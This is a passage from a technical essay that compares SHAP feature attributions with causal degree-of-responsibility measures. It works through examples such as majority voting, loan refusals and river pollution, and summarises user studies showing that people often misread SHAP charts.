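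The largest recent benchmark, SelectArena, does not include SHAP. Schäfer and colleagues compared 15 methods, including LOCO, on 71 real datasets with five types of model, in 79,875 total runs. Two tree-based rankings and the F-test offered the best trade-offs between accuracy and speed, and the F-test was the most balanced choice when stability and the ability to reject noise also counted. Methods that add or remove features step by step were slow and unstable, and performed poorly under the benchmark's limit of one hour per selection.

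The F-test scores each column by its own relationship with the outcome and ignores all the others, so it cannot detect copies. It still does well, which suggests that redundancy is often less of a problem in real data than in constructed examples. A SHAP ranking might therefore also do well despite its treatment of copies, but SelectArena provides no direct evidence of that.

When redundancy is a known problem, one can remove redundant features before computing the scores. *ReSHAPe* (2026) does this for medical images described by 285 features. It finds groups of highly correlated features, keeps one from each group, and then ranks the remaining features by SHAP score. A small set of features chosen this way preserved performance on three image datasets with five types of classifier. In the example with two copies, the first step would remove B or C, and the remaining copy would score 1/2,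 the same as A.

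## Would a theory of causation and responsibility serve better?

A judge who wants to know what caused one applicant's refusal is asking about actual causation, which concerns particular events rather than general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer." Computer scientists have a precise definition of actual causation and a measure based on it, the degree of responsibility. This measure often suits a question about one outcome better than an average does. In the two-feature regression tree, the feature that fixes the output has a SHAP score of zero but a responsibility of 1. However, responsibility does not reflect how likely the alternatives are, and some causal questions cannot be answered without a causal model.

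### What counts as a cause

The usual legal test is that A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) gives an example where this test fails. Two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet her throw is plainly the cause.

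Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that covers such cases. It applies to a causal model M, which has a set of variables and an equation for each of them. Factors outside the model make up the context u. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in this model and context. [X ← x′]φ means that φ would be true if someone set X to x′ and the equations then determined everything that depends on X. X = x is a cause of the outcome φ if these conditions hold:

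- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. Both the cause and the outcome actually happened.
- AC2: One can divide the variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and find values x′ and w′ such that
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′]¬φ
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no part of it satisfies AC2 alone.

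Part (a) applies the but-for test under changed circumstances, called a contingency. It requires that changing X prevents the outcome when W is set to w′. Part (b) requires that the contingency alone does not prevent the outcome, even if some variables in Z return to their actual values.

For the bottle, the model needs variables for the throws and for the hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, and Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's does not hit. In the contingency where Billy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause. The same argument fails for Billy. In the contingency where Suzy doesn't throw, part (b) also requires checking what happens when "Billy's rock hits" is set back to its actual value, no, and then the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws.

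The 2001 definition turned out to be too generous. Suppose that a prisoner can die in two ways: B fires a gun that A has loaded, or C fires a gun that C has loaded. A does load the gun, but B never fires it, and the prisoner dies from C's shot. Under the 2001 definition A's loading is a cause of the death, because of the contingency in which B shoots and C doesn't. Halpern and Pearl tightened part (b) in 2005 to exclude this case. In 2015 Halpern simplified the definition by allowing only contingencies that hold variables at their actual values w:

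(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ

Part (b) then holds automatically. Suzy's throw is still a cause, because whether the bottle shatters depends on it if we hold "Billy's rock hits" at no. But when two events would each have been enough, the 2015 definition counts the two together as the cause and each one as only part of it.

### Three voters

Under the 2001 definition, every vote for a winning candidate is a cause of her victory whether she wins 11–0 or 6–5, but each voter seems less responsible in the 11–0 win. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), therefore defined a variable's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before changing this one would change the outcome. A variable that is not a cause gets 0. In the 11–0 win, five other voters must switch before one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility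 is 1/6, compared with 1 for each of the six who voted for the winner in the 6–5 win.

A smaller election shows how this differs from a SHAP score. Three people vote 0 or 1, and the output is the majority's choice. For the SHAP scores, assume that all eight combinations of votes are equally likely. The expected outputs for each coalition of known votes are then:

| Known votes | Votes (1, 1, 1) | Votes (1, 1, 0) |
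|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Voter 1 or voter 2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Voter 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 3 and one other | 1 | 1/2 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the marginal contributions over the six orders gives the SHAP scores:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Votes (1, 1, 1)** | | | |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SHAP score | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
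| **Votes (1, 1, 0)** | | | |
| Responsibility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SHAP score | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 |

In the unanimous vote, one other voter must switch before any given vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/2. Each voter's SHAP score is 1/6, because the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 1/2 is split equally among the three voters.

After the 2–1 vote, voters 1 and 2 are both decisive, so their responsibility rises to 1. Their SHAP scores also double, but this is because the three scores must still add up to 1/2 and voter 3's is now −1/6. Voter 3's vote lowers the expected output if it becomes known first or second, and changes nothing if it becomes known last. Voter 3 has no responsibility for the result, because a vote for 0 cannot have caused a 1, but the negative SHAP score shows that this vote made a 1 less likely.

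### Responsibility for a prediction

A classifier fits this theory easily if one treats its features as independent inputs to a single equation. Under the 2015 definition, a cause is then a smallest set of features whose change alters the output, which is exactly a formal contrastive explanation. A feature's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it, as *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) notes for simple models of this kind. Responsibility is therefore zero for the irrelevant features and positive for all the others, so it adds degrees to the critics' yes-or-no notion of relevance. (The responsibility index of Biradar and colleagues divides by the size of an abductive explanation instead.)

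In the two-feature regression tree, changing feature 1 alters the output and changing feature 2 does not, so feature 1 has a responsibility of 1 and feature 2 has a responsibility of 0. In the model that requires a steady job and a clean record, both features have a responsibility of 1 for an applicant who meets both conditions, and 1/2 for an applicant who meets neither. These values do not depend on how rare a clean record is.

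The measure is less informative about the applicant whose credit score was 510, below the cut-off of 520. More income, fewer missed payments or more years at her address could each have reversed the refusal alone, so all three features have a responsibility of 1. These equal values don't reflect that, compared with the average applicant, her missed payments lowered her score by twice as many points as her income did.

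A feature's responsibility also depends on the definition of causation. Written as a classifier, the prisoner's case outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or if x₃ is 1. For the input (1, 0, 1), only x₃ is relevant. Under the 2001 definition, x₁ still has a responsibility of 1/3 because it becomes decisive after two other changes, but under the 2015 definition it has none.

### The RESP score and credit decisions

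*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) adapts responsibility to classifiers and takes some account of likelihood. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to a customer, Alice, but gave one to a past customer who differed from her only in being born in Luxembourg. Her place of birth therefore has a responsibility of 1, but it is a poor explanation, because the bank refused nearly everyone else who differed from her only in that way.

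The RESP score deals with this by drawing the feature's value at random. Let L be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. Let e′ be the applicant after the features in a set Γ have taken new values w, chosen so that the bank still refuses. The score of feature i is

( L(e′) − E[L(e′ with a random value for feature i)] ) / (1 + |Γ|)

The calculation starts with an empty Γ and enlarges it until the score is no longer zero, using the values w that make the score largest. For the three voters, the scores are 1/4 each after the unanimous vote, and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 after the 2–1 vote. These scores are half the voters' responsibilities, because a randomly drawn vote differs from the actual one half the time.

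Bertossi and colleagues also prove a link to SHAP. When Γ is empty, the numerator is the feature's marginal contribution when it joins last. This contribution is one term of the feature's SHAP score, with weight 1/n in a model with n features. The other terms are its marginal contributions to coalitions that still lack other features, and voter 3's whole score of −1/6 comes from these terms.

The researchers compared RESP and SHAP on credit data from a public competition run by the scoring company FICO. Their model used 23 features and classified 1,020 people in the test data as high risk. As a reference, they used an explanation that other researchers had designed for this type of model, which uses the model's internal weights. They measured the agreement between two lists of top-four features by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. The average agreement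 was 0.276 between RESP and the reference, 0.213 between SHAP and the reference, and 0.263 between RESP and SHAP. RESP was slightly closer to the reference on this measure, but neither score matched it closely. SHAP shared at least one top feature with the reference a little more often (88.5% of cases against 86.8%). RESP gave no explanation for 101 people, because the researchers allowed at most one other feature to change.

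The reference is also an imperfect standard. For one person, it ranked two features about late payments first, although changing either alone would not have altered the decision. RESP favoured an external risk rating, and raising that rating from 61 to 81 would have altered the decision.

A bigger problem is that the two scores used different reference distributions. RESP drew each feature independently, while SHAP averaged over matching rows of the data. Once a few features were known, few or no other rows matched, so features added later contributed nothing. The time since the last credit inquiry was the most frequent top feature for both RESP and the reference but never for SHAP, and Bertossi and colleagues consider this an artefact of the distribution. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how responsibility compares with averaging.

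They could not have used the same distribution for both. Computing SHAP scores with independent features is intractable in general, and RESP hardly ever finds an explanation in raw data, because it needs near-identical cases with different outcomes. With 30 features of ten values each and 10,000 rows, a random case has at most about a 1 in 5,000 chance of an explanation in which up to eight other features change. (The paper gives a tenth of that, but its formula yields 1 in 5,000.)

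### Explaining images

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024; journal version June 2026) describes ReX, a tool that ranks pixels by responsibility. It uses a variant called sufficient responsibility, which measures how few pixels must be kept rather than how few must be changed. A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of pixels that includes it and preserves the classification when all other pixels are set to a fixed value.

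An exact calculation would have to check every set of pixels, so ReX approximates. It divides the image into four random rectangles, tests their combinations on the model, and subdivides those that preserve the classification. It repeats this from 20 random starting divisions and averages the results. Finally, it adds pixels from the top of the ranking until the model returns the original classification.

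Chockler and colleagues also applied this last step to the rankings of other tools. The table shows the average share of the image that each ranking needed on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, for three neural networks. KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP estimate Shapley values, and Grad-CAM reads the network's internal layers.

| Network | ReX | Grad-CAM | LIME | GradientSHAP | KernelSHAP |
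|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.3% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 28.6% | 66.9% |
| ViT | 16.9% | 62.8% | 22.5% | 38.7% | 54.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 13.9% | 43.6% |

ReX did best, but it is the only one of these tools that looks for small sufficient sets. KernelSHAP's results suggest that, at default settings, its ranking of so many pixels contained little information. This is stronger evidence against the estimator than against exact Shapley values.

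A different test, deletion, covers the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. On ResNet50, GradientSHAP scored best at 0.10 (lower is better), and ReX scored 0.34. Chockler and colleagues reject this test because many images contain several sufficient patches (one photograph of a starfish had four), so covering one leaves the others intact. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to find what suffices, but the 2004 measure of responsibility concerns what would change the outcome, which is closer to what deletion tests.

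ReX treats pixels as causally independent. Chockler and colleagues defend this by pointing out that covering one part of a picture doesn't alter the rest. But *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that almost all of the covered images ReX uses are unlike anything in the training data. Interventional SHAP scores have the same weakness.

### A test with responsibility as the answer key

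Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, measured directly how far Shapley values are from responsibility. They generated random logical formulas with three to ten variables, ten formulas for each size, and trained a network to compute each one without error. They then compared several tools' scores with the exact responsibilities on every possible input. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two sets of scores have the same proportions. For formulas with ten variables, the averages were:

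| Method | Only AND and OR | Also NOT and exclusive OR |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX (ReX for tabular data) | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |

In this experiment, Shapley estimates were further from responsibility than the other methods' estimates, especially for formulas in which the same value of a variable can raise or lower the output depending on the other variables. But the experiment cannot show that responsibility is the better measure, because it treats responsibility as the correct answer. Even exact SHAP scores would differ from responsibility in the three-voter example, where one score is negative.

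### Many routes, unlikely routes and the cost of finding them

A feature's responsibility depends only on the smallest number of other features that must change to make it decisive. Suppose that one feature would become decisive if any one of ten others changed, and a second feature only if one particular feature changed. Both have a responsibility of 1/2.

The probability of the route from cause to effect doesn't matter either. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) compares two people who each start a fire at a petrol station by dropping a match. One stands next to the pump. The other is two hundred feet away, but the match sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station. Both dropped matches are causes, although the second person seems less responsible. The RESP score solves only half of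 this problem, because it averages over the feature's own values but still uses the most favourable contingency, however rare.

Unlikely contingencies can produce strange results, as in an example that Halpern takes from Jonathan Livengood. Candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. If there is also a candidate C with no votes, the original definition counts the two votes for B as causes of A's victory. This is because if eight of A's supporters switched to C, A would lead C by 9 to 8, and a B voter who also switched to C would create a tie. The 2004 formula then gives each B voter a responsibility of 1/9, almost as much as the 1/8 it gives each A voter. Under the 2015 definition, the B voters have no responsibility for the result.

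Finding the shortest route can require searching exponentially many sets. Deciding whether a single variable is a cause is already NP-complete under the 2015 definition, and harder still under the 2001 definition. Chockler and Halpern prove that computing the degree of responsibility then takes only a logarithmic number of further questions of the same difficulty, so most of the difficulty is in establishing causes. The problem is easy for a formula in which each variable occurs once. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues compute all responsibilities for such a formula in two passes. The first counts the fewest changes that would reverse each part of the formula, and the second uses these counts to find how many other changes each variable needs. Exact SHAP scores are also intractable in general, so neither measure is clearly easier to compute.

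### A bank that checks credit only for men

Urbaniak and colleagues describe a bank that rejects all women and checks only men's credit records. Alice, a woman with bad credit, applies and the bank rejects her. Her gender is the cause, since the bank never checked her credit record.

The inputs and outputs alone do not reveal this. The bank approves only men with good credit, so its rule has the same form as the model that requires a steady job and a clean record. Alice meets neither of the bank's conditions. Changing only one of her features would not get her approved, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. SHAP also gives the two features equal values. If half of all applicants are men and half have good credit, independently, each feature gets −1/8.

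The theory gives the right answer only with an additional variable, "failed a credit check", which is true for men with bad credit and false for Alice. If that variable stays false, the bank approves Alice when her gender changes but still refuses her when her credit changes, so her gender is a cause. Telling the two features apart this way requires information about how the bank reaches its decisions, which isn't available to an explanation tool that can only query the finished model.

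A causal model is also needed when features influence one another, as when a new job changes how long someone has lived at an address. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies the 2015 definition to such cases, but someone must first specify how the inputs are related, and two people with different causal models may reach different verdicts. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this an advantage because people can then argue about which model describes the world better, as courts already do. This helps a judge who can hear evidence about the bank's procedures, but software that has to explain thousands of predictions a day rarely has such evidence.

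### Responsibility and shares

Responsibilities do not add up to a fixed total, so they cannot divide a bill. Halpern describes two companies that pollute a river and kill the fish. Company A dumps 100 kilograms and company B dumps 60. The table gives their responsibilities under the 2015 definition for three possible lethal amounts. It also gives their Shapley values if a group of companies has the value 1 when its pollution alone would kill the fish, and 0 otherwise:

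| Lethal amount | Responsibility of A and B | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 80 kg | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 50 kg | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The Shapley values are the same whether both companies were needed or either was enough. Their degrees of responsibility differ between these cases, but using those to set payments at 120 kilograms would make the companies pay for twice the damage. A court might use responsibility to describe each company's part in the event and Shapley values to split the costs, or it might use neither. Chockler and Halpern point out that under joint and several liability, a principle of American law, the owner of a $100 bottle can recover the full amount from Suzy if Billy has no money, even if both rocks hit at once.

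The theory has its own average, the degree of blame, which Chockler and Halpern define as a person's expected responsibility given what they thought possible before acting. If ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, that marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If none of them knows who has the live bullet, and each considers all ten rifles equally likely to hold it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

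Urbaniak and colleagues build averaging into the definition of a cause, much as Shapley's formula averages over coalitions. The 2015 definition requires only that some set of variables, held at their actual values, reveals the dependence. Their measure, probabilistic causal impact, takes a weighted average over many such sets. For each set, it combines the probability that the outcome persists if the candidate cause stays as it was with the probability that the outcome changes if the cause changes. The score can therefore reflect how many routes there are and how ordinary they are. They use random sampling in place of the exhaustive search.

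Under certain conditions, the score is provably positive exactly for actual causes. In Alice's case, it ranks gender above credit. When the variables are not held at their actual values, it ranks credit above gender, as SHAP does in the paper's comparison. Sampling can miss a cause that only a rare set reveals, and the method needs a causal model that can simulate alternatives. Shapley's axioms fix the weights, but here the analyst chooses them, so two analysts with the same causal model can get different scores.

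## What do people take Shapley values to tell them?

People often read Shapley values as answers to questions that the values do not address. In a 2026 experiment, people who saw a chart of SHAP scores recognised only 29% of the time that a question could not be answered from the chart. Data scientists and published researchers make similar mistakes.

There are two possible reasons. The charts may have poor labels and instructions, which better labels and teaching should fix. Or the scores may answer a different question from the reader's, as the critics say, in which case teaching can only make readers aware that they need a different explanation.

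### Data scientists and the score axis

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, an early study of people who build models for a living, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then planted such problems in US census data from 1994, in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as careless handling of missing values might do.

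Eleven data scientists explored the data and a trained model. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), whose single-feature functions can be plotted directly. All received a tutorial and three types of chart: a ranking of features by overall importance, a plot of one feature's scores across many cases, and the scores for a single prediction.

Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Ten of the eleven doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, but only four noticed anything odd about age 38, and only three noticed that two education columns contained the same information. Even so, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user ran a separate test on age, found that it agreed with the chart, and concluded "All's good!" The chart accurately represented the model, but the model had learned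 from false ages.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who saw charts of the same data and models. When the researchers asked what the score axis represented, very few could explain it. These figures combine both tools:

| Description of the score axis | Single prediction | One feature across cases | Overall importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
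| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People in the last group often thought the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual income class. The axis titles, "Score" for the GAM and "Shap value" for SHAP, did little to prevent this mistake. This is the best evidence that labels and teaching caused it.

GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users, felt more confident and reported less mental effort. But interventional Shapley values for a GAM are the GAM's own scores minus their averages, so its advantage probably came from its charts, or from the more complicated model that SHAP was used to explain, rather than from a better kind of score.

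The survey also asked whether the model was ready for deployment, and about two thirds of participants rated it favourably. Half of the participants had seen manipulated charts that showed the least important features as the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but their deployment ratings did not differ significantly from the others'. Many participants relied on the model's performance figures and their own experience. Others invented reasons for what they saw. One SHAP user, for example, suggested that widowed people earn more because they inherit assets. Participants who had more experience of machine learning, and those who read the charts more accurately, gave lower ratings. Understanding the charts seems to make people more cautious, although no feature score can show by itself that a model is fit for use.

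### Judging whether a prediction is correct

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 102 undergraduates to judge whether a model was right to classify each of ten people as a high earner. For each person, the students first saw the feature values and the model's confidence, and then the SHAP scores as well. Their accuracy was 59% without the scores and 61% with them. A further test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more.

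A second experiment, with 57 participants, used 13 features instead of five and also found no significant difference. But its estimate is much less precise, and is consistent with SHAP either halving the odds of a correct answer or more than doubling them.

The scores influenced how people reasoned. For the model's prediction of one pupil's maths result, 11 of the 29 participants who saw SHAP scores mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not see them. But noticing a feature did not help people judge the prediction better.

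This result fits the critics' charge better than it fits the complaint about labels. The participants had basic knowledge of explainable machine learning, and SHAP scores explain how a prediction differs from the average, not whether it is correct. To find errors with them, people must compare the scores with their own knowledge. Some of the students did this and grew suspicious when, for instance, a capital gain lowered someone's predicted chance of a high income. This works only if their intuition is more accurate than the model.

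Professionals have not done better. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment in which fraud analysts reviewed real past transactions. Seeing explanations from SHAP, LIME or a third method did not improve their decisions compared with seeing only the model's score. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues likewise found that Shapley values made people more confident but no better at the task.

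Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared SHAP with three other types of explanation. They divided 288 people into six groups, each of which decided on eight loan applications. One group had no AI, and another saw a model's prediction with its confidence and accuracy. The other four also saw an explanation: SHAP scores, similar cases, a rule, or three counterfactuals. The model was wrong about three of the eight applications.

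The odds of a correct decision were about 1.4 times as high with SHAP as with no AI, and about 1.5 times as high with counterfactuals, but neither result met the study's strict significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.035 and p = 0.015). The other two explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. In an analysis that Cau and Spano had not planned in advance, counterfactuals were associated with better decisions, and the coefficients imply that nearly all of the gain came from applications the model had got wrong. That would make counterfactuals useful for catching the model's errors, though participants found them harder to understand than SHAP scores.

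Some null results may occur simply because people spend little time on the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found this for many participants in an online study. In such cases, a better score or label would have made little difference.

SHAP does better when researchers ask people for their opinions of it. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* surveyed 12 cardiologists about reports that combined SHAP scores with text from a language model. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey did not test whether the reports improved the cardiologists' diagnoses.

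### Predicting the model and changing its output

Asking people to predict what a model will do is a fairer test of SHAP than asking them to judge whether the model is right, because the scores describe the model. Weerts and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which explanations of this kind significantly improved people's predictions. People may also use the scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed, but the scores do not contain that information.

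Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, measured how often this happens. Their 316 participants, most of whom knew little about AI, saw a model's scores for applicants for a higher credit card limit. Half saw SHAP values, and the other half saw ICE curves, which show how one applicant's prediction changes as a single feature varies.

SHAP users could tell from their chart which features had the biggest impact and whether a feature's current value had raised or lowered the prediction. The correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation" when the question was whether raising a feature would raise the prediction, what the applicant could change to reach a certain score, or whether a feature was the most important one for all applicants.

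Some participants saw only the chart and a brief note. Others first practised with a chatbot that pointed out the chart's limits when they asked about something it did not show. For a third group, the chatbot also supplied an explanation that did answer the question. Nobody could use the chatbot during the test. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| | Chart only | Chatbot explains limits | Chatbot also supplies another explanation |
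|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, questions the chart answers | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, questions beyond the chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, questions beyond the chart | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The first row favours SHAP, because most people could read what the chart showed. The second row supports both accounts of the failures. Teaching people about the limits of SHAP scores raised their accuracy by 21 points, so poor instruction was part of the problem. But they still got half of these questions wrong, and they improved further when they had practised with an explanation that answered the question they were asking.

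The chatbots might have taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often, but that is unlikely to be the whole effect, because accuracy also rose on the questions that the chart did answer. A more serious limitation is that an unsupported inference can still be correct. If more on-time payments always help, someone who sees a negative score for a low payment rate and recommends raising it will be right. The study measures how often people read too much into the scores, but not how often this leads them to bad decisions.

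Xuan and colleagues had earlier interviewed nine people without training in machine learning. Four used the sign and size of a SHAP score to infer what would happen if the feature changed. One of the four reasoned that three features had negative scores because their values were low, "and we need to increase them". People made similar mistakes with other explanations. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones for the original prediction, and all nine tried to read importance from ICE curves. Showing all the explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes, because people often kept to the explanation they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed.

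An earlier experiment suggests that counterfactuals may still be the safer choice. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature importance but were less likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them.

People also struggle to choose an effective change when an explanation contains the information they need. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict a neural network's output and then alter one feature to get a different output. Some saw the weights of a linear model that approximated the network, some saw a decision tree, and some saw both. Weights helped most with data on wine quality, where the relationships were close to linear, and the tree's rules helped most with data on mushrooms, where they were not. With both datasets, people were worse at changing the output than at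 predicting it.

These weights are coefficients, so unlike Shapley values they show how the linear model responds to a change. Part of the difficulty must therefore come from the task itself. No controlled study seems to have yet compared the changes people choose using SHAP scores with those they choose using counterfactuals.

### Experts and published research

Experienced data scientists can also be confused about what a score means. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP charts to explore data on *Titanic* passengers. On ten questions about the model and its explanations, novices averaged 80.9% and experts 74.2%, but with so few participants this gap could easily be due to chance. Novices tended to treat the charts as the truth, while experts distrusted them, partly because they could not work out what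 the values meant. After a tutorial, one expert said, "I'm not sure if minus 0.86 is actually a slope".

Sarpong and Commey report that some applied papers mistake a Shapley value for a slope, claiming that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's Shapley value. Another thousand in income would raise the refused loan applicant's credit score by 2 points, but under this misreading, her income's Shapley value of −30 would mean a drop of 30 points. A label such as "difference from the average applicant" might prevent this mistake, but it would not give the expert the slope.

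Researchers also treat the scores as facts about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examines business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, 94% of which used SHAP. It classifies 42.5% of the papers as interpreting the scores in problematic ways, such as treating a feature's score as evidence of its real effect on the outcome. People can make the same mistake with counterfactuals, which also describe only the model.

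One of the claims it criticises is that features with positive mean SHAP values should be chosen because they have positive effects. This is wrong even as a description of the model. Swapping a case and its baseline reverses the sign of every score, so if the cases and baselines come from the same population, each feature's exact interventional scores average to zero. A positive mean shows only that the explained cases differ from the reference cases, or that the software has made an estimation error.

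Such beliefs can outlast the explanation that produced them. In *Explained*, Bauer et al. (2023) studied laypeople playing an investment game and property experts estimating prices for real German apartments. Feature-based explanations changed how participants weighed information, and the effects carried over into related tasks. People adjusted their beliefs more readily when an explanation matched what they already thought, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate.

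## How can an explanation method be matched to the question asked?

Users can match many explanation methods to a question by choosing how to withhold features from the model, which behaviour of the model to observe, and how to summarise the results. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 methods, including SHAP and LIME, differ mainly in these three choices. They call these methods removal-based explanations. Someone who knows what she wants to ask can therefore often assemble a suitable method instead of using the most popular one. But she cannot learn what she can feasibly change from any combination of these choices.

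### Three choices

The simplest way to remove a feature is to set it to zero or another default value. One can also average the model's output over values from the data, using the interventional or the conditional value function, or over all possible values, treated as equally likely. Retraining the model without the feature takes more computation. A surrogate, which is a single extra model trained to imitate the original when some inputs are missing, can replace retraining and takes less computation.

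Covert and colleagues argue that two popular techniques do not fully remove a feature. Blurring a photograph hides small details, but a mountain remains visible. For tabular data, LIME replaces a category with one of the other categories, so the replacement depends on the value it is supposed to hide.

The second choice is what to measure while features are missing. It can be the model's output for one case, its error for that case, or its average error over a whole dataset. Measuring error requires knowing the true outcomes.

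The third choice is the summary. One can remove each feature alone from the full set, add each feature alone to the empty set, average over coalitions, or look for a small set of features that is enough to keep the output high. Some well-known methods combine the choices as follows:

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Interventional or conditional average | Output for one case | Shapley value |
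| LIME (tabular data) | Different values for the removed features | Output for one case | Coefficients of a linear model |
| Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) | Retraining | Error on the dataset | Remove one feature |
| Permutation test | Interventional average | Error on the dataset | Remove one feature |
| SAGE | Conditional average | Error on the dataset | Shapley value |
| Minimal image representation | Filling in from neighbouring pixels | Output for one image | Smallest set that keeps the output high |

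LOCO and permutation tests differ only in how they remove a feature. SHAP and LIME are also closer than they look. LIME chooses the numbers b₀, …, b_d that minimise

Σ π(S) × ( b₀ + Σ b_i − v(S) )²

where the outer sum runs over coalitions S, the inner sum runs over the features in S, and π(S) is the weight of the coalition. (LIME usually adds a penalty that favours short explanations.) Without the penalty, equal weights for all coalitions produce Banzhaf values. If only the full coalition and those missing one feature have any weight, the result is the effect of removing each feature alone. Shapley values result from the weights

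π(S) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) )

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fit has to be exact for both, and the scores therefore add up as the efficiency axiom requires.

### One applicant, one change at a time

The model that requires a steady job and a clean record gives an output of 1 to an applicant who has both. As before, 80% of applicants have a job, half have a clean record, and the two are independent. The first row of the table gives the SHAP scores, and each of the other rows changes one choice:

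| Change | Job | Clean record | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.45 | How far did each feature move the output from the average applicant's? |
| Removal: all values equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 | How far did each feature move the output from the average over all possible inputs? |
| Behaviour: squared error, if the applicant later defaults | −0.225 | −0.615 | How much did each feature improve the prediction? |
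| Behaviour: variance of the output among all applicants | 0.06 | 0.18 | How much does each feature account for differences between applicants? |
| Summary: remove one feature | 0.2 | 0.5 | How much would the expected output fall if only this feature became unknown? |
| Summary: add one feature | 0.1 | 0.4 | How much would this feature alone raise the expected output? |
| Summary: smallest set with an expected output of at least 0.75 | Not in the set | In the set | Which features are enough to make approval likely? |

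In the third row, the output stands for the predicted probability that the applicant will repay. Both scores are negative because the features that raised the prediction also made it wrong. In the last row, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 1 would put both features in the set, which would then be the abductive explanation.

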